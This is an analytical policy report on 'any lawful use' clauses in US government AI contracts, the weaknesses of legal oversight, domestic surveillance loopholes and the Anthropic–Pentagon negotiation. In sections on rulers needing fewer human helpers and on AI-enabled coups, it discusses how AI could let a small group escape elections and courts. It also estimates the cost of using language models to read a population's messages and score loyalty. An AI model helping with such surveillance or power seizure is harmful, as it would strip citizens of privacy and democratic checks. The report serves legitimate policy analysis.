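The legal commentary *Governance as a "Blocker"* points out that the clause moves responsibility for managing risk from the supplier to the government. That would be reasonable if the government were also strengthening its own checks. The commentary criticises Hegseth for weakening those checks with a memorandum that treats testing and contracting procedures as obstacles that officials can waive.

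### A similar clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) has proposed its own AI clause. It circulated an early version in January 2026 and a fuller draft on 6 March, a week after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. In *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the law firm Burr & Forman called part of the March draft a clear response to that dispute.

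The March draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for as long as the contract lasted. Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI* notes that the GSA did not define that phrase. The draft also made the contractor responsible for the compliance of any other company whose model the contractor used. A developer that objected to a lawful use would have had little ability to withdraw before the contract ended.

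The draft also covered technical limits, which the Pentagon's order on usage policies did not mention. It barred a model's guardrails from blocking lawful government tasks but did not require the supplier to retrain the model. The supplier would probably have had to switch off a classifier that blocked a lawful search, but it might have been able to leave a trained refusal in place.

The GSA had planned to add the clause to its main government-wide purchasing schedule in the spring, but it postponed the change and extended the comment period to 3 April (GovWin IQ, *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). On 17 June it published a revised version in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and opened a formal round of comments (Holland & Knight, 2026).

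The revision focuses on protecting government data in large language models. It requires contractors to ensure that a model follows "unbiased AI principles", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the revision's narrower licence but called the duties it would pass down to developers of open-weight models unworkable. The complaint is fair, since such a developer may have no contract with the government and may not know that an agency is using its model.

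Comments closed on 3 August, and the GSA does not appear to have adopted a final clause since. It could adopt one through formal rulemaking or through a deviation from its purchasing regulation, according to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026).

### The case for relying on law

An "any lawful use" clause only stops a supplier from adding its own prohibitions to those already in law. An attack that violates the law of war is still unlawful under such a contract, and so is a search that lacks a required warrant. There are good reasons to leave prohibitions to the law.

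Legislators make statutes in public and can be voted out, while a developer writes its usage policy in private and may grant exceptions that outsiders never see. Company policies have not proved especially durable either; Google's ban on weapons, for example, lasted less than seven years.

The law also applies equally to every supplier's models. If each supplier kept its own list of forbidden uses, a planner working with three companies' models would have to know three lists, and a task might stop halfway when it passed from one model to another. The law even covers open-weight models and software the Pentagon writes itself, which no developer's contract can cover.

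The government's overseers can see things that a developer cannot. Anthropic, for example, cannot read its military customers' prompts. The Pentagon's inspector general, an internal watchdog, published an evaluation of the department's AI governance and purchasing in November 2024 (*Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's*, 2024). Congress has its own auditors and controls the budget. Courts can order an agency to stop. Members of the armed forces have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and a court-martial can punish them for obeying one.

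These arguments are persuasive for most military work. A software company is badly placed to judge whether a particular strike is proportionate, and a commander should not have to persuade the company. But the arguments assume that the relevant rule is a law, that it covers the use in question, and that someone independent of the user can enforce it. Those assumptions often fail in the cases that anti-concentration limits are meant for.

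### Who decides what is lawful

When an agency wants to use AI in secret, its own staff are the first to decide whether the use is lawful. They may refer a difficult question to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch and can keep its opinions secret. Both may judge the question honestly, but because nobody outside the government knows about it, there may be no opponent to argue the other side before a judge, as there would be in an ordinary legal dispute.

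The best-known failure of this system came after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, an essay by anonymous guest writers, says that the Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush claimed the president could authorise the mass collection of phone and internet records without warrants. A supplier that had agreed to "any lawful use" at the time would have had no contractual ground to object, because the government's lawyers had approved the programme.

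Defenders of the clause can also draw on this history, because the law did correct the abuse. Justice Department officials threatened to resign over the programme, the government later moved it under a court's supervision, and Congress ended it in 2015. But the correction took well over a decade, and a government would need much less time than that to identify and arrest its opponents using AI.

Someone who wants a court to intervene earlier must have standing, which means showing that the government's action has harmed them or is about to. Secrecy makes this hard. The protesters in the hypothetical case would not know that an analyst had listed them, so they could not show a judge any harm. *All Lawful Use* says that courts have broadly denied standing to people who wanted to challenge the president's claimed power over foreign intelligence surveillance, and that the executive's view has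 therefore become the rule in practice.

Standing is also hard to establish when the government is using weapons. In 2010 the father of Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American citizen in Yemen, sued to stop the US government from killing his son, who was reportedly on a target list. A federal judge dismissed the case, ruling that the father lacked standing and that the courts should leave such decisions to the elected branches. A US drone strike killed the son the following year. The judge had reasons for leaving wartime targeting to the president and Congress, but his ruling also shows that courts may do little to enforce the legal limits in an "any lawful use" clause when the use is lethal.

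A supplier with its own restriction in the contract is in a better position to sue. As a party to the agreement, it can claim a breach without proving that the government broke any statute. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the supplier would have to show that the use was illegal, usually without seeing how the system was used or the legal opinion behind that use.

### Statutes, orders and policies

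Much of what governs military AI ranks below statute, and the people it binds can change it themselves.

| Kind of rule | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | A duty to notify Congress when the Pentagon waives its policy on autonomous weapons |
| Presidential order or memorandum | The president | The June 2026 order to rewrite that policy |
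| Pentagon directive | The defence secretary or deputy secretary | Directive 3000.09, the policy itself |
| Pentagon memorandum | The official who issued it, or a superior | The 2021 guidance on responsible AI |

The 2021 guidance shows how weak the lowest kind of rule can be. Its six tenets include department-wide oversight and real-time monitoring of AI systems. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the main auditor for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not follow the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

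Most of the ten teams had at least begun to follow the tenets, and some projects were still young. But the office that teaches the rest of the Pentagon about the guidance had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the guidance is "not a department instruction". The auditors did their job, which supports the case for public oversight, but an official who ignores the tenets has not broken the law.

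The January memorandum weakened these lower rules further. Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to align all existing AI policy with his strategy, and the board he created can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. He made legality the only limit in contracts while ordering changes to many rules that suppliers might have expected to count as law.

### Directive 3000.09

Autonomous weapons are the clearest example, because the main American rule on them is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems". The directive dates from 2012. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, signed the current version in January 2023. The directive applies to weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention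 by an operator".

The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires their designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Senior officials must also approve some systems before formal development begins and again before they are fielded. In the Department of Defense's account of the 2023 update, an official called the update "a clarification, not a major change".

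The limit depends mostly on the word "appropriate," which the US government has called "a flexible term" whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the kind of fighting. *All Lawful Use* objects that the institution that wants to use the weapon also decides what is appropriate. Its writers say they are not experts on autonomous weapons, though they consulted a specialist in national security law.

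Some flexibility is sensible. A ship's defences may have only seconds to stop a missile, while a system that searches a city for particular people should leave much more to a human. A single rule for both would either endanger the ship or be too lax for the city. But a standard this flexible gives a supplier very little basis for objecting if it thinks the Pentagon has gone too far.

Hicks signed the directive without a vote in Congress, and Hegseth can replace it the same way. Congress has passed legislation concerning the policy. For example, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the Pentagon to notify legislators of waivers, but it does not make the policy itself a statute. In July 2026 a Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

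On 5 June President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that a hurried revision could endanger American troops and allies. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that other Democrats in Congress feared the administration wanted to weaken safety rules and human involvement.

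The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new directive, so it may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without releasing it. Regular review is a good idea, since the technology changes quickly and the previous update took more than ten years. But suppliers that accepted "any lawful use" in the meantime cannot know what rule on autonomous weapons will apply for most of their contract.

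The Pentagon is meanwhile organising for autonomous warfare. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to have a new command operating by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise such a command, and officials intend to discuss the powers they want with legislators by the end of December. If Congress does not pass the legislation, according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". This shows how far the department expects to get without a new statute, though it is not evidence of illegality, since a secretary may delegate powers he already has.

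### When the technology or the law changes

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that Directive 3000.09 is also losing its force without being amended. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system does, but people still apply it mainly to drones and missiles. Separate software can combine sensor data, assign targets and decide when to strike, then send instructions to weapons that would not count as autonomous by themselves. Reviewers who examine only the drone therefore miss the software that made the decision.

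CSIS wants the directive to cover any software agent that can select and engage targets in this way. Its argument is more convincing because it also wants the United States to adopt autonomy faster, and warns that Russia is already learning from its use in Ukraine. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* also favours a modest update. The gap in the directive matters to developers of general-purpose models because their models are more likely to be used in the software that directs weapons than inside a missile.

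Statutes have the same weakness. Legislators often leave an activity unregulated because it is too expensive to do on a large scale, as reading millions of private messages used to be. If AI makes the activity cheap, it remains lawful until Congress acts, whereas a company can prohibit it in its usage policy within days.

Automation can also remove the people who enforce the law. The duty to refuse unlawful orders protects the public only if orders go through people who might refuse them. *All Lawful Use* makes this its main objection to fully autonomous forces, because a ruler whose machines obeyed every order would no longer have to fear that soldiers might refuse to fire on protesters. The case for the clause therefore relies partly on a safeguard that some lawful uses of AI would weaken.

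The hardest case is a government that changes the law to free itself from it, because an "any lawful use" clause would permit whatever the new rules allowed. Voters usually elect a government to change the law, and a supplier should not hold a democracy to statutes it has replaced. But an anti-concentration limit is meant for the rare government trying to escape elections and courts. Such a government might rewrite directives, obtain favourable legal opinions and, if it controlled the legislature, pass new statutes. It could also remove the officials who oversee it. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general.

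One possible remedy is to tie a contract to the rules in force on a particular date. A U.S. Senate bill similarly defines the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI "as in effect on January 1, 2025". OpenAI's agreement refers to the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, and the company says that later changes would not loosen the agreement's terms. *All Lawful Use* questions this, because the agreement also grants use for "all lawful purposes" without naming a date, and contracts normally follow the law as it changes. Clearer drafting could solve that problem, but the Pentagon would have reason to resist it. A contract that preserved an old rule after the law had relaxed would forbid some lawful uses, and Hegseth's memorandum directs Pentagon buyers to obtain models without such limits.

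## Why domestic uses matter most for concentration of power

Government uses of AI that could help someone escape elections or courts are mainly those aimed at the government's own citizens, including the politicians, judges and journalists who hold it to account. Most of what a government could do with AI under an "any lawful use" clause would not help with this. Using AI to plan supply convoys or translate foreign radio traffic, for example, leaves voters and judges as free as before.

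### Why rulers need other people

No ruler can watch, police and administer a country alone. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators rely on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government. These people can refuse an order, carry it out badly or tell someone about it. In October 1989 the East German security forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 demonstrators march, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, exposed surveillance programmes that his colleagues had kept secret.

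Even rare refusals and leaks can restrain a ruler, because a large operation gives them many chances to happen. Suppose each person working on an illegal programme independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. With 500 people, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. With ten people, it is about 90%. These numbers are only illustrative, since real officials influence each other, but they show why it matters whether a programme needs hundreds of people or a handful.

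AI could reduce the number of people a ruler needs by doing the work of clerks and analysts. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that the need for human helpers limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, and that autocracies equipped with AI would not have this limit. That goes too far for current technology, since people still have to run the data centres and make the arrests, but a ruler who needs fewer people can choose them more carefully.

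The argument applies to democracies too. Democracies normally have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own people, and Amodei worries that a few officials with AI tools could get around them. Davidson and his co-authors also think a small group could seize power in an established democracy by using AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking. They list heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to try. Sorting citizens by political opinion requires much less capable AI, so that danger could arrive earlier.

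Foreign operations do much less to weaken these checks. Winston Churchill's government, for example, lost an election two months after winning the war in Europe. A government that wants to stay in office regardless of the voters has to identify its opponents at home and act against them. Amodei therefore argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rejects mass domestic surveillance and mass propaganda outright, but considers autonomous weapons and strategic planning harder cases because a democracy may need them to defend itself.

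Amodei has a stake in this argument because he heads a company that was about to fall out with the Pentagon over these limits. But he also lists AI companies among those who might abuse the technology, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres.

### What American agencies may buy

US law protects records of a person's movements quite well when the government demands them from a phone company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant based on probable cause to obtain a long history of someone's location from the company. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 also restricts what phone and internet companies may give law enforcement without legal process.

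Data brokers gather much the same information from phone apps, websites, shops and public records, and the government can buy it like any other customer. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) calls this the "data broker loophole", because an agency that buys the data avoids both the constitutional rule and the 1986 law.

The most detailed official account is a report that a panel of outside advisers wrote for the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the 18 US intelligence agencies (ODNI 2022). The advisers reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, had told Congress that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercial data for intelligence. They took no position on whether that was correct, but they suggested several theories that might support it. One is that people generally lose constitutional protection for information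 they have given to a company, with *Carpenter* as a limited exception. Another is that intelligence agencies have special needs that the ruling does not cover. A third is that the broker may be entitled to consent to the sale on its own.

Another part of the explanation is Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and which still sets the basic rules for American intelligence. It directs each agency to adopt procedures that allow it to collect "publicly available" information about Americans. The CIA and the Pentagon define that term to include anything the public can get "by subscription or purchase". Phone location data that any company could buy therefore falls into the same legal category as a newspaper. The CIA's rules also steer officers towards bought data, because they direct officers to prefer less intrusive methods and count the collection of public information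 among the least intrusive.

ODNI's advisers thought the category had become absurd because a person in 1981 could choose an unlisted telephone number and usually stay out of the newspapers, whereas few people today can avoid leaving a trail of commercial data. They warned that an agency could use such data "to identify every person who attended a protest or rally". They also found that the agencies did not know how much of this data they were buying. In response, ODNI (2024) announced stricter procedures for the most sensitive kinds of commercial data. By March 2026 it was unclear whether these procedures still applied, according to FedScoop's *Privacy advocates sound alarm on ‘data broker loophole’ used by FBI* (2026), and law enforcement agencies had published nothing similar.

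Police use of bought data is well documented. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told a Senate hearing on 18 March 2026 that the bureau buys commercial information and that it "has led to some valuable intelligence for us". Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, asked him to promise not to buy Americans' location data. Patel replied that the FBI "uses all tools", although a spokesperson later said Patel had not stated that the bureau buys location data. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees immigration enforcement, has allegedly bought such data too, and more than 70 Democrats in Congress asked its inspector general to investigate. In *FBI Says Why Get a Warrant When You Have Kash*, Uren (2026) wrote that the risk of abuse used to be theoretical and now feels more immediate. Patel's testimony does not establish that the FBI has abused the data or analysed it with a language model.

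Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, defended the purchases at the same hearing. He argued that if anyone else can buy the data and it helps the FBI find a child molester or a cartel leader, the FBI should buy it. He compared it to rubbish left on the kerb, which police may search without a warrant. That comparison is weak because people know when they put out their rubbish, but few know what their apps sell. His argument about access is stronger, since it would be odd if an advertiser could see something that a detective could not. But a car rental company cannot send armed agents to break down someone's door, as Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute told FedScoop, and an anti-concentration limit is meant to address that difference in power.

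### Private messages and Section 702

Brokers can sell a lot of data about what people do, but private messages are harder to buy. The government collects many of these messages under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets intelligence agencies make American phone, email and cloud companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies collect those messages too, and the FBI and others can later search the collection for an American's messages without a warrant.

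Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance has continued. The special court that supervises it reportedly approved another year of collection in March, and existing orders stay in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives 17 March 2027 as the last day of collection. After that, if Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

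Supporters want to renew the law before the new Congress arrives in January. One plan is to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Wyden and other critics want Congress to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages. Negotiators had not settled the matter by mid-November.

The courts have not settled the warrant question either. In February 2025, a federal court ruled in *United States v. Hasbajrami* that the government generally needs a warrant for such searches, the first court to do so according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The case has gone to appeal. CSIS's *Section 702* argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, as when an FBI agent gets a suspected tax cheat's returns from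 the tax authority. But people knowingly send the government their tax returns, unlike their emails to relatives abroad.

The rules on these searches have had some effect even without a warrant requirement. The FBI reports making 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. Agencies must also search the collection in a targeted way, as Astral Codex Ten explains, whereas they can analyse most bought data in bulk. For AI surveillance of a whole population, bought data is therefore the bigger gap in the law.

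The president may also try to replace the lapsed statute with an executive order. Six days before Section 702 expired, Cotton and another senior Republican senator asked the administration to prepare one, "if necessary", to authorise surveillance that would fill the gap.

### How separate records become a profile

Brokers often sell location data that identifies each phone by a code instead of its owner's name. An analyst can usually work out the name by finding where the phone is at night and looking up who lives there. The analyst can then add other records that brokers sell, such as voter registrations, purchases, bankruptcies and web browsing, and anything in the agency's own files. Ordinary database software can do most of this.

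Language models are most useful for the parts of surveillance that ordinary software handles badly. They can work out that two records with different spellings and addresses belong to one person, and they can interpret what people write. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a government that wants every message about a certain dissident. A search for his name misses anyone who avoids using it, and no agency has the staff to read a month of everyone's texts. A model could read them all, infer whom people are talking about, and give each citizen a score for "presumed loyalty".

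The law may not prevent this. Amodei writes that it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation people have in public. Until recently the recordings would have been nearly useless, because nobody could have listened to them all. AI could transcribe and interpret them, and combine them into a picture of most citizens' attitudes. Even if the government obtained each recording lawfully, legislators may never have considered that it could build such a picture when they decided what to forbid.

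### What it would cost to read everyone's messages

By a rough calculation, a government could now use a language model to read a whole population's communications for little money. Language models process text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose a government collects 5,000 tokens a day, or some 3,700 words of messages, posts and transcribed speech, for each of 330 million people. That makes 1.65 trillion tokens a day. At $0.10 per million tokens, a model could read all of it for $165,000 a day.

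Prices vary widely between models, and a better model costs more, so the table gives the same sum at higher assumed prices.

| Assumed price per million tokens | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $165,000 | about $60 million |
| $1 | $1.65 million | about $600 million |
| $10 | $16.5 million | about $6 billion |

The United States spends roughly $100 billion a year on intelligence, so it could afford even the last row.

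The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, needed far more people. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time employees for a population of some 16 million, or about one for every 180 people, as well as a larger number of informers. At the same ratio, the United States would need about 1.8 million employees. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total would be $180 billion a year, and any of them could leak information. Comparing the Stasi with a model that only reads messages is partly unfair to the Stasi, because its staff also recruited informers, searched flats and interrogated people.

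The calculation also assumes that the government already has the text. The government has no lawful way to get most Americans' private messages in bulk, and end-to-end encryption prevents even the companies that carry the messages from reading many of them. Transcribing speech, storing the results and writing reports on individuals would all cost extra, but a large state could probably afford it. Access to the data is therefore a much more serious obstacle than the price of the model.

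Errors are another problem. Suppose the government is looking for 10,000 protest organisers, and the model finds them all but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other people. Its list would have about 340,000 names, only 3% of them correct. A police force that has to prove its case in court could do little with such a list. A ruler who wanted to frighten people might not mind the mistakes, and could also have many of them corrected. At ten minutes per name, about 30 people could check the whole list in a year.

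Someone would still have to act on the list. The Stasi knew a great deal about the East German opposition in 1989, but this knowledge did not save the government once its forces stopped confronting the crowds. Surveillance is most useful to a ruler earlier, while the opposition is small and a few arrests or dismissals can keep it from growing. It can also make enforcement easier by identifying the police officers and soldiers who are likely to refuse orders.

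### Existing law and legitimate uses

American law already forbids some of this. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their rights to free speech and assembly. The CIA's guidelines prohibit collecting information on Americans "solely for the purpose of monitoring" such activities, and ODNI's advisers wrote that the intelligence rules bar collection for domestic political purposes. Agencies also sometimes restrain themselves. The Defense Intelligence Agency told the advisers that it had allowed searches of its American phone location data only five times in two and a half years.

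The analyst in the hypothetical case would therefore need a better reason than wanting to know who opposes the government. But these rules protect much better against a careless official than against a leader determined to get around them. The Privacy Act makes an exception for authorised law enforcement activity, so an agency might say that it was looking for violent people at the two demonstrations. The word "solely" in the CIA's guidelines leaves similar room for a mixed purpose, and the president can amend Executive Order 12333, on which the guidelines rest.

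Surveillance also has legitimate uses, and a crude limit would block them. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that, by the government's account, Section 702 contributes to over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. Commercial data can show how people move after an earthquake or during an epidemic. Homeland Security officials told ODNI's advisers that a commercial database helps them avoid mistaking one person for another, which protects innocent people.

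A well-drafted limit could allow all of these uses. Disaster planners need to know how many people left a city, but not their names. A detective with a warrant is looking for one suspect. A developer could allow both and still forbid using its model to identify or rank large numbers of people without individual suspicion.

However, such a limit would miss an important danger. A government might escape its checks nearly as well by watching a few thousand legislators, judges, journalists and election officials as by watching 330 million people, and this would not usually be called mass surveillance. Governments could do this before AI, but they needed teams of people to follow the targets and read their mail. The argument from human cooperation therefore supports a second limit, on surveillance of political opponents and officials, however few they are.

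### People outside the United States

Foreign uses of AI can concentrate power too. Amodei fears that a country with much better AI than its rivals could dominate them militarily, and even that one dictatorship could come to rule the world. A drone army built for a foreign war could also be used at home. Amodei's main worry about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people might operate such an army without anyone else's cooperation, which applies equally to drones bought to defend Taiwan and drones bought to police Chicago.

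Domestic uses are the greater danger as long as other states can defend themselves. A country under threat has an army and perhaps allies to protect it, but citizens usually have no such protection from surveillance by their own government. A democracy that gave up military AI might also leave its allies exposed to an autocracy that kept it. But if one government pulled far ahead of the others in AI, its foreign uses could be as dangerous as its domestic ones.

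A limit that protects only Americans also leaves most of the world unprotected. Section 702 already targets only foreigners abroad, and a warrant requirement for Americans' messages would not change how agencies search everyone else's. The exception Anthropic sought from the Pentagon covered mass surveillance of Americans. Foreigners have the same interest in privacy, so the distinction is hard to defend ethically.

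A rule that protects only Americans makes more sense as a limit on concentration of power, because the US government has far more power over Americans than over people in Portugal, and Americans can vote it out. By the same reasoning, a developer selling to Portugal's government should protect the Portuguese from that government, which a rule about Americans does not do. A rule about citizens also fails to protect everyone a government controls. Israel's Unit 8200, for example, used Microsoft's cloud to store the phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, most of whom cannot vote in Israeli elections. A limit consistent with this reasoning would cover everyone the customer can arrest, regardless of citizenship.

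## Anthropic's negotiation with the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon negotiated for about six months over two restrictions on Claude, against its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon said it wanted neither use, yet the talks broke down in February 2026, resumed within days and then failed for good. The best evidence of what the two sides told each other is a series of emails between Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, which became public at the end of June through one of Anthropic's lawsuits.

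### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

The talks began in September 2025 over a plan to add Claude to the Pentagon's chatbot service, GenAI.mil, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with a federal appeals court in Washington. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic described this as an abrupt change because the Pentagon had accepted its restrictions until then.

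Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept those two.

Surprisingly, the dispute started with GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work. One source told Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) that the "all lawful use" requirement hardly matters for such work, because people mostly want help with their PowerPoint slides. It matters much more on classified networks, where the military analyses intelligence and plans operations. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reports that the Pentagon insisted on the same standard in both settings. OpenAI, Google and xAI then worked only in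 unclassified settings, so they could lift their ordinary guardrails there with little immediate effect. Anthropic's model was already on the classified networks, so the company would have given up its limits where they mattered most.

### Amodei's reasons

Amodei argued mainly that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. A mistake could kill American troops or civilians, and Anthropic's training and testing did not show that Claude could avoid such mistakes. On 15 January he sent Michael a detailed set of proposed guardrails. He wrote that they were based on Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

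Manufacturers often tell customers what a product cannot safely do, and Anthropic knew Claude's faults better than the Pentagon did. But the military tests its own weapons and decides when they are ready, so Michael could reasonably answer that the Pentagon should make this decision too.

Amodei's case against domestic surveillance was more about the law than about Claude's reliability, though he did warn that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He told Michael that US law permits domestic surveillance, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026), so a promise to obey the law would not rule it out. In his public statement of 26 February, as Fortune (2026) reported, he added that AI can combine individually harmless public data into a portrait of any citizen.

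He had described the political danger in his January essay. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use the company's AI tech* (2026) quoted the essay's warning that an AI reading billions of conversations could "detect pockets of disloyalty forming, and stamp them out before they grow". This concern is about democratic values, so making Claude more reliable would not resolve it.

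Using both kinds of reason may have made Anthropic's position harder to interpret. In the emails, Amodei often stressed the model's faults, which did not question the Pentagon's authority over military decisions. In court, Anthropic said that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". An official who focused on the technical arguments might have expected Anthropic to relax both limits as Claude improved, while one who focused on the essay might have suspected that reliability was a polite excuse. Both reasons were probably sincere, but the Pentagon could fix only the problem of reliability.

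### The exchange of drafts

Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. The district court called their private negotiations "consistently respectful", although some of Michael's messages were blunt. In January, after weeks of silence, he wrote that he was "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV". Amodei restated his two limits, and Michael called the proposed guardrails "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles".

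Anthropic and the Pentagon also disagreed about defensive weapons. Michael wrote that "there is no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive ones, which suggests that Anthropic had proposed to treat them differently. He had a point, because a drone that guards a base may kill people just as an attacking drone does. But the two sides could have agreed on something narrower, such as an exception for interceptors that shoot down incoming missiles. Anthropic says it had already agreed to missile defence.

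On 15 February, Amodei told Michael that some of Anthropic's intent may have been "lost in the back and forth on legal language", according to the email published in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026). Later that month the Pentagon proposed new wording, which Amodei told Michael seemed to "completely remove our redlines". Anthropic said publicly that the Pentagon had framed the text as a compromise but added "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will", as OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) reported.

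A few words could easily remove most or all of a contractual restriction's effect. For example, a contract that forbids "unlawful mass surveillance" adds nothing to the law, and one that forbids mass surveillance "except as authorised by the department" adds very little.

One disputed clause apparently covered the "bulk acquisition and analysis of data". According to Coinlive, Amodei wrote in an internal memo that the Pentagon had asked to remove it near the end of the talks. Coinlive is a weak source because it was relaying a leak at second hand. If the account is right, the request concerned the central disagreement. The clause would have barred the analyst in the hypothetical case from using Claude on the purchased location records. A general ban on "mass surveillance" might not have, since an agency could deny that analysing lawfully bought data was surveillance.

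A senior administration official told Axios that there was considerable grey area around what the two limits covered. The official said it was unworkable for the Pentagon to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or to have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. A general phrase such as "mass surveillance" does leave many cases open, but a more specific clause, such as the one on bulk data, would have reduced the grey area.

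### The alleged offer of a telephone call

Michael's accusation that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations stems from a meeting on 4 December. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said there that the Pentagon would have to call them for an exception.

*The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, contains a milder account from a defence official. The official said Michael asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental ballistic missile heading for the United States, and characterised Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out." The official placed the meeting in January, whereas Albergotti had reported an exchange in early December about hypersonic missiles.

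An Anthropic spokesperson called the official's account "patently false" and said the company had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. In its brief, Anthropic denies ever asking for "any sort of approval role" in the Pentagon's operational decisions.

Without a transcript, it is impossible to tell who is right. "Would have to call" describes a requirement to get permission, while "could call" describes an offer to help with a doubtful case. Amodei may have meant to sound flexible, and Michael may have thought he was claiming a veto. Either way, the call would have concerned only permission under the contract, since Anthropic could not switch off a delivered model.

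### Claude and the capture of Maduro

The two sides also disagree about a question Anthropic reportedly asked Palantir about Claude's use in the capture of Nicolás Maduro. A senior administration official told Axios that an Anthropic executive raised it "in such a way to imply that they might disapprove", because troops had fired on people during the raid.

Anthropic denied this. Its spokesperson said the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

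Both accounts could describe the same conversation, since a question that one executive considered technical might have sounded like criticism to the other. Michael later told the court that the Anthropic executive had questioned whether it was proper to use the technology in the operation. But the district court found that the government's record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law, morality or something else. Michael also identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use. His March memorandum described the use as "clearly permitted" under the existing terms, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

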